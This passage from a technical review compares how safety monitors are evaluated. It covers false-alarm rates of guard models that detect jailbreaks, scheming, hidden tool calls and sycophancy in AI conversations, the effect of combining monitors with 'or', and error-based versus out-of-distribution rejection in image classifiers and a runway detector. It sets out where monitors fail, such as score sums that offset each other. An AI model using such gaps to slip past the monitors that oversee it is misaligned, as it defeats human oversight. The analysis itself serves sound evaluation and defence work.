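The developers conclude that companies can easily remove such false alarms once someone has checked that the inputs are harmless. That seems right for a language that causes enough alarms for people to notice. But the 7.6% false-alarm rate is still nearly eight times the intended rate, and the next unfamiliar but harmless kind of conversation would need its own examples. Training the detector to treat Swahili as ordinary might also make it miss more harmful Swahili conversations, a possibility MOOD does not test.

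### Other users and other languages

False alarms can rise without a change of language. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that use a language model's internal values to identify jailbreaks. It set their thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot, one detector, MTK, had a false-alarm rate of 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model.

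With Llama 2, MTK detected an average of 96.5% of attacks at the Dolly threshold. At that threshold, the false-alarm rate was 23.6% on ToxicChat and 20.0% on WildChat, another collection of real conversations, rather than the intended 5%. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend measuring false alarms on traffic like that in deployment and reporting detection separately for each type of attack.

*Trust The Typical* makes a stronger claim about languages. Its detector learns what safe prompts look like and flags those that differ. The paper says it trained the detector only on safe English text and reports an AUROC between 97.7% and 98.2% in each of 14 languages. But the multilingual test prompts were all harmful, and they were compared with safe prompts from a single general collection. A detector that flagged Korean prompts merely for being in Korean could have done well on the Korean test. The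 high AUROC in English shows that the detector responds to more than language, but its false-alarm rate on harmless Korean prompts is unknown. The Swahili result shows that such a rate can reach 98%.

### Alarms joined by "or"

An operator with several monitors may flag a conversation if any of them raises an alarm. This can only increase detection, but each monitor also adds its own false alarms. With K monitors that each have a false-alarm rate F, the combined rate is between F, if they all flag the same safe conversations, and KF, if they never flag the same one. If their false alarms are independent, it is

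combined false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − F)^K

Six monitors at 1% can thus reach 6%, or 5.9% if their false alarms are independent.

This matters for one of MOOD's experiments, which tested whether more varied training data help a guard model recognise new kinds of misbehaviour. For each test set, the developers trained six guard models, each with a different one of the other six test sets added to its training data. They counted a conversation as detected if any of the six models flagged it, and called this the "union". They compared the union with a single model trained with all six sets added. They set each model's threshold separately to give 1% false alarms.

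| Test set | Any of six models | Single model, all six sets |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Faked tool results | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 90.7% | 88.5% |

The developers conclude that variety helps with some kinds of misbehaviour, but not reliably. The comparison favours the union because its false-alarm rate can be up to six times the single model's, so the single model's large leads on scheming and hidden tool calls are more impressive than they look. On scheming, the single model also beat the union with all six underlying language models the developers tested.

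The union's leads on jailbreaks, sycophancy and controlling are weaker evidence against variety. For the original guard model, doubling the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% raised average detection by about five points. That increase would be enough to explain the union's leads on sycophancy and controlling, and most of its lead on jailbreaks. The six models share much of their training data, so their false alarms probably overlap and the combined rate may be well below 6%. The developers could settle the question by tightening the thresholds until the six models combined flag only 1% of safe conversations.

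MOOD's ensemble of five guard models already works this way. It uses the highest of the five models' scores, so it flags a conversation when any model exceeds a common threshold. MOOD set that threshold to give 1% false alarms for the ensemble as a whole. At that threshold, the ensemble detected 37.1%, slightly less than the single guard model. The five models' scores were so similar that combining them could add little.

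The combined scores for guard models and OOD detectors also keep false alarms within 1%, because each sum gets one new threshold. But a sum can miss OOD inputs that raise one score and lower the other, as *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) shows with two independent, normally distributed scores. For in-distribution inputs, each score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If OOD inputs shift the means to 1 and −1, the sum has the same distribution for both groups, so it detects OOD inputs no better than chance.

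At a 1% false-alarm rate, the sum detects 1% of these OOD inputs, while separate thresholds, each set at 0.5%, together detect about 6%. If the OOD means are instead 1 and 1, the sum detects 18% and the separate thresholds 11%, so the better method depends on the OOD inputs. In MOOD, adding perplexity lowered detection of hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 0.1%, perhaps because those conversations had ordinary perplexity that offset a high guard score.

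Magesh and colleagues give a rule for joining any number of scores with "or" while limiting the total false-alarm rate to α. It calculates a conformal p-value for each of K scores and sorts them from smallest to largest. It then flags the input if, for any i, the i-th smallest satisfies

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ αi / (CK)

where C is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, multiplied by a safety margin for the limited size of the calibration set. The limit holds with high probability however the scores depend on one another, provided that the calibration set is large enough.

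At a 10% false-alarm rate, a joint detector combining 11 scores from a CIFAR-10 classifier caught between 97.0% and 98.0% of OOD images across four datasets. The best of three single-score detectors caught between 92.3% and 96.0%. The 11 scores measured different properties of the network, so combining them raised detection even with the total false-alarm rate held fixed.

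## Aircraft landing and image classifiers: which rejections count as false alarms

MOOD counted alarms on Swahili, an unfamiliar but harmless input, as false. The same question of how to count such alarms arises for monitors that guard an image classifier. If the classifier correctly labels a photograph unlike any in its training data, rejecting the label prevents no mistake.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor's real purpose is to reject wrong predictions, and that researchers should evaluate how well it does this. They call an input out-of-model-scope if the model's prediction for it is wrong. Two classifiers trained on the same images can make different mistakes, so an input may be out-of-model-scope for one but not the other.

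### Four combinations of input and prediction

| Input | Prediction | Rejection, if the target is OOD inputs | Rejection, if the target is wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Right | False alarm | False alarm |
| In-distribution | Wrong | False alarm | Correct rejection |
| OOD | Right | Correct rejection | False alarm |
| OOD | Wrong | Correct rejection | Correct rejection |

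The targets differ in how they treat wrong predictions on in-distribution inputs and correct predictions on OOD inputs. If an OOD image shows a class the model wasn't trained to recognize, every label it can give is wrong, so correct predictions on OOD inputs occur only when the conditions change but the classes stay the same.

Guérin and colleagues, for example, tested a classifier that labelled 93.7% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as they brightened the photographs in three steps. They see no objective way to decide at which step the photographs become OOD, but anyone with the true labels can check whether a prediction is right.

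Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, make the same objection and show that the OOD target can penalise a better classifier. They tested two ImageNet classifiers on pictures of familiar objects in unfamiliar styles. A standard network labelled 36.2% correctly, and CLIP, a network trained on more varied data, labelled 60.6% correctly. A detector based on softmax confidence, set to flag 5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, flagged 28.4% of the restyled pictures with the standard network and 7.7% with CLIP. The CLIP version scores much worse as an OOD detector because a perfect one would reject all the restyled pictures, including the 60.6% that CLIP labelled correctly.

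### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues paired each of three in-distribution datasets with nine OOD sets. Some OOD sets contained unfamiliar classes, some contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and the rest contained adversarial attacks, small changes designed to cause errors. With two networks per dataset, this gave 54 test cases.

The OOD images were known in advance, so the experiments could simulate a perfect detector that flags all of them and nothing else. On the unfamiliar classes, it still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases. It missed a larger share with altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions. A developer who saw only the detector's perfect OOD result would overestimate the system's safety.

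The 7% depends on how many OOD images the test set contains. With N in-distribution images, a classifier of accuracy a, and M images from unfamiliar classes,

share of errors caught = M / (M + (1 − a)N)

If the classifier is 93% accurate on familiar images and the test set has 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unfamiliar images, the perfect detector catches 93.5% of errors. With only 100 unfamiliar images, it catches 12.5%, because most errors are then on familiar images. OOD inputs are usually rare in service, so the objection is stronger than it appears from the published figure.

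Guérin and colleagues also compared how well six monitors detected wrong predictions and OOD inputs. The box monitor caught the largest share of wrong predictions but not of OOD inputs. They conclude that OOD experiments are unreliable for choosing a monitor to catch errors.

However, the monitors were not compared at the same false-alarm rate. The box monitor had a fixed operating point, while each of the others used the threshold with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of detection rate and precision. The box monitor may have caught more errors simply by rejecting more images. F1 can also favour extreme thresholds. In 116 of the 864 experiments in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), the threshold tuned for F1 rejected every test image.

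Averly and Chao provide better evidence that the ranking depends on the target, because they set all five detectors to reject 5% of correctly classified ImageNet photographs. MSP, the simple softmax detector, caught more misclassified ImageNet photographs than the other four with every network they tried. On images from unfamiliar classes, no detector was consistently best, and MSP often did worse than others with the more accurate networks.

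### Unknown errors and lucky answers

Guérin and colleagues point out that errors are easy to count on labelled datasets. But developers can label only the inputs they have collected, and a monitor should also protect against conditions nobody foresaw. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of inputs a model handles correctly "purely theoretical", because finding it would require the true answer for every possible input. An OOD detector needs only a sample of familiar inputs.

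A monitor that relies on the classifier's uncertainty can also miss confident errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) distinguishes uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about whether the input is OOD. A network trained to tell cars from trucks may classify a dog as a truck with high confidence, because it never had to learn what distinguishes dogs from either. Many OOD detectors use the classifier's internal values, so they fail for the same reason. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance. This supports checking the input separately from the classifier.

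A right answer on an unfamiliar input may also be luck. A classifier that guesses at random among ten classes is right a tenth of the time, and a runway detector might rely on a background colour that is different at the next airport. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that test results alone cannot reliably distinguish a model that uses a sound method from one that relies on accidental cues.

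Their monitor checks the internal features of a network that locates the corners of a runway. It discards the prediction if too few task-relevant features, such as runway edges and markings, are active, however confident the output is. They also call such inputs out-of-model-scope, but they mean that the features are missing, not that the prediction is wrong. The monitor distinguished images with a runway from images without one with an AUROC of 0.96. This is evidence that it can detect a missing runway, but the experiment did not test whether it can identify predictions that are correct by luck.

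Luck doesn't explain 80% accuracy on thousands of brightened photographs with ten possible labels, though it is a good reason to distrust a single right answer. The OOD target is easier to defend where developers have no labelled examples of the new conditions. It also suits alarms meant for something other than stopping errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes using alarms to trigger retraining and a review of the safety case, and for those purposes an unfamiliar input is worth reporting even if the prediction was right.

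### The same false-alarm rate over different inputs

The false-alarm rate still needs to be fixed when the target is wrong predictions, since a monitor that rejects everything also catches every wrong prediction. For this target, the rate is the share of correct predictions that the monitor rejects, rather than the share of all in-distribution inputs.

Suppose a classifier labels 8,000 of 10,000 in-distribution images correctly, and two detectors each reject 500 of the 10,000. Both have a 5% false-alarm rate for the OOD target. If the first detector rejects 100 of the correctly labeled images and the second rejects 350, their false-alarm rates for the error target are 1.3% and 4.4%. To compare them at 5% on that target, researchers would lower both thresholds until each detector rejected 400 of the 8,000 correctly labeled images.

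Averly and Chao set their thresholds this way. Every detector caught more images from unfamiliar classes than it did with a 5% limit on all in-distribution images, because rejected misclassified photographs no longer counted toward the limit. They calculate the rate only on in-distribution images, so they need true labels but no OOD data to set the threshold. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) also uses correctly classified images, but takes them from the training set, so the false-alarm rate may be higher on new images.

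Dang and colleagues tested whether OOD examples help in choosing a threshold for catching errors. The best thresholds came from combining in-distribution images with examples of the same kind of change as in the test. When such examples aren't available, they recommend using in-distribution images alone, because adding other kinds of OOD images gave no overall benefit.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

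The four researchers behind the out-of-model-scope objection had already proposed three measures of a monitor's effect on a whole system. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define them in terms of expected safety and progress on the system's mission, so that some errors can count more than others. In the simplest version, every error counts equally. For n inputs,

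safety gain = wrong predictions rejected / n

residual hazard = wrong predictions accepted / n

availability cost = right predictions rejected / n

For example, suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong, and its monitor rejects 120 of these along with 80 of the 800 it got right. The safety gain is 0.12, the residual hazard is 0.08 and the availability cost is 0.08. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate e, here 0.20. The measures convert to the usual rates as follows:

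detection rate for errors = safety gain / e

false-alarm rate = availability cost / (1 − e)

In the example, these are 60% and 10%. Two monitors with equal availability costs on the same model and the same images also have equal false-alarm rates.

Converting safety gain and availability cost to rejection rates can show that a monitor is useless. Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors on CIFAR-10 photographs, some with altered lighting. One used features from an autoencoder and had a safety gain of 0.184 and an availability cost of 0.304, so it rejected 57% of wrong predictions and 45% of right ones. The other used the classifier's own features and had a safety gain of 0.074 and an availability cost of 0.154. It therefore rejected 23% of each group, which is no better than rejecting predictions at random.

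Availability cost measured per image can also be a poor guide to availability in use. In a driving simulation, Guerin and colleagues measured an availability cost of 0.065 for a monitor for pedestrian detection when they counted images. When they counted lost driving time, it was 0.80, because the first alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. The monitor prevented half of the accidents.

### Three checks on a runway detector

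The April 2026 study by Dario and colleagues applied these measures to software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the software on 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 others, all showing different runways. The software's output counted as wrong if it missed the runway, outlined it too inaccurately or reported an extra one, which happened on 20.2% of the test images.

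They combined three monitors:

- The operating-conditions monitor uses the aircraft's position and orientation to check that it is within the range of approaches the system was designed for.
- The OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects it if any value is extreme compared with the training images.
- The error monitor is a box monitor that checks each runway the detector reports.

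The last two columns below are calculated from the published measures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong images rejected | Right images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| Conditions + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
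| Conditions + error | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% |
| OOD + error | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Together, the three monitors rejected about half of the wrong images, at an availability cost of about 0.3. But they also rejected 39% of the right images, and random rejection at that false-alarm rate would have caught 39% of the wrong ones. Among the images that all the monitors accepted, 17.7% were wrong, compared with 20.2% without any monitor.

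Dario and colleagues compared the monitors at different availability costs. All three had similar safety gains, but the error monitor's availability cost was less than half that of either other monitor. If the error monitor also rejected inputs at random until its false-alarm rate matched the OOD monitor's, its detection rate would rise to 29%, compared with the OOD monitor's 20%.

The same calculation casts doubt on the benefit of combining all three. With enough random rejections to match the combination's false-alarm rate, the error monitor would catch 47% of wrong images, compared with 48% for the combination. There were only about 450 wrong images, so the standard error of the 48% is more than two percentage points.

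Dario and colleagues consider the monitors complementary because their safety gains nearly add up when the monitors are combined. This shows that the monitors mostly reject different images, but not that they are good at finding errors. Monitors that rejected images independently at random would also look complementary, because the combination rejects every image that any one monitor rejects, whether or not that rejection is useful.

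Whether a rejection counts as a false alarm depends on what the monitor is meant to catch. The operating-conditions monitor rejected 20.5% of the images because the aircraft was outside the permitted range of approaches, as it was designed to do. But the detector was right on 78% of those images, compared with 80% of the rest, so most of the rejections were false alarms if the monitor is meant to catch wrong predictions.

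### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity, and tested the OOD and error monitors. These are some of the results, again converted to rates:

| Corruption and severity | Images the detector got wrong | OOD monitor: wrong / right images rejected | Error monitor: wrong / right images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
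| Fog, low | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Fog, high | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Brightness, high | 61% | 100% / 100% | 34% / 25% |
| Gaussian noise, low | 32% | 100% / nearly 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Gaussian noise, high | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The OOD monitor rejected practically every image with strong fog, high brightness or noise. It therefore did very well at identifying these images as OOD, but it did not distinguish the detector's wrong predictions from its right ones. Dario and colleagues defend such rejections as a precaution and consider them acceptable because these corruptions are rare. The argument is convincing for heavy noise, where the detector was wrong on 82% of images, but weaker for strong fog, where it was right on 71%.

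Availability cost can be misleading when the error rate changes. The OOD monitor rejected practically everything at both low and high noise. Its cost fell from 0.679 at low noise to 0.184 at high noise only because the detector made fewer correct predictions for the monitor to reject.

The error monitor was still useful in fog, but with noise it rejected a larger share of the images the detector got right than of those it got wrong. This is probably because the monitor checks only the runways the detector reports. If noise makes the detector miss the runway, the monitor has nothing to check and accepts the image.

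To compare the monitors at the same false-alarm rate, researchers could widen the OOD monitor's accepted ranges until it rejected 8% of the correct predictions on clean images, as the error monitor does, and then run both on the corrupted images. The OOD monitor would probably still reject the heaviest noise, but it might accept much more of the fog.
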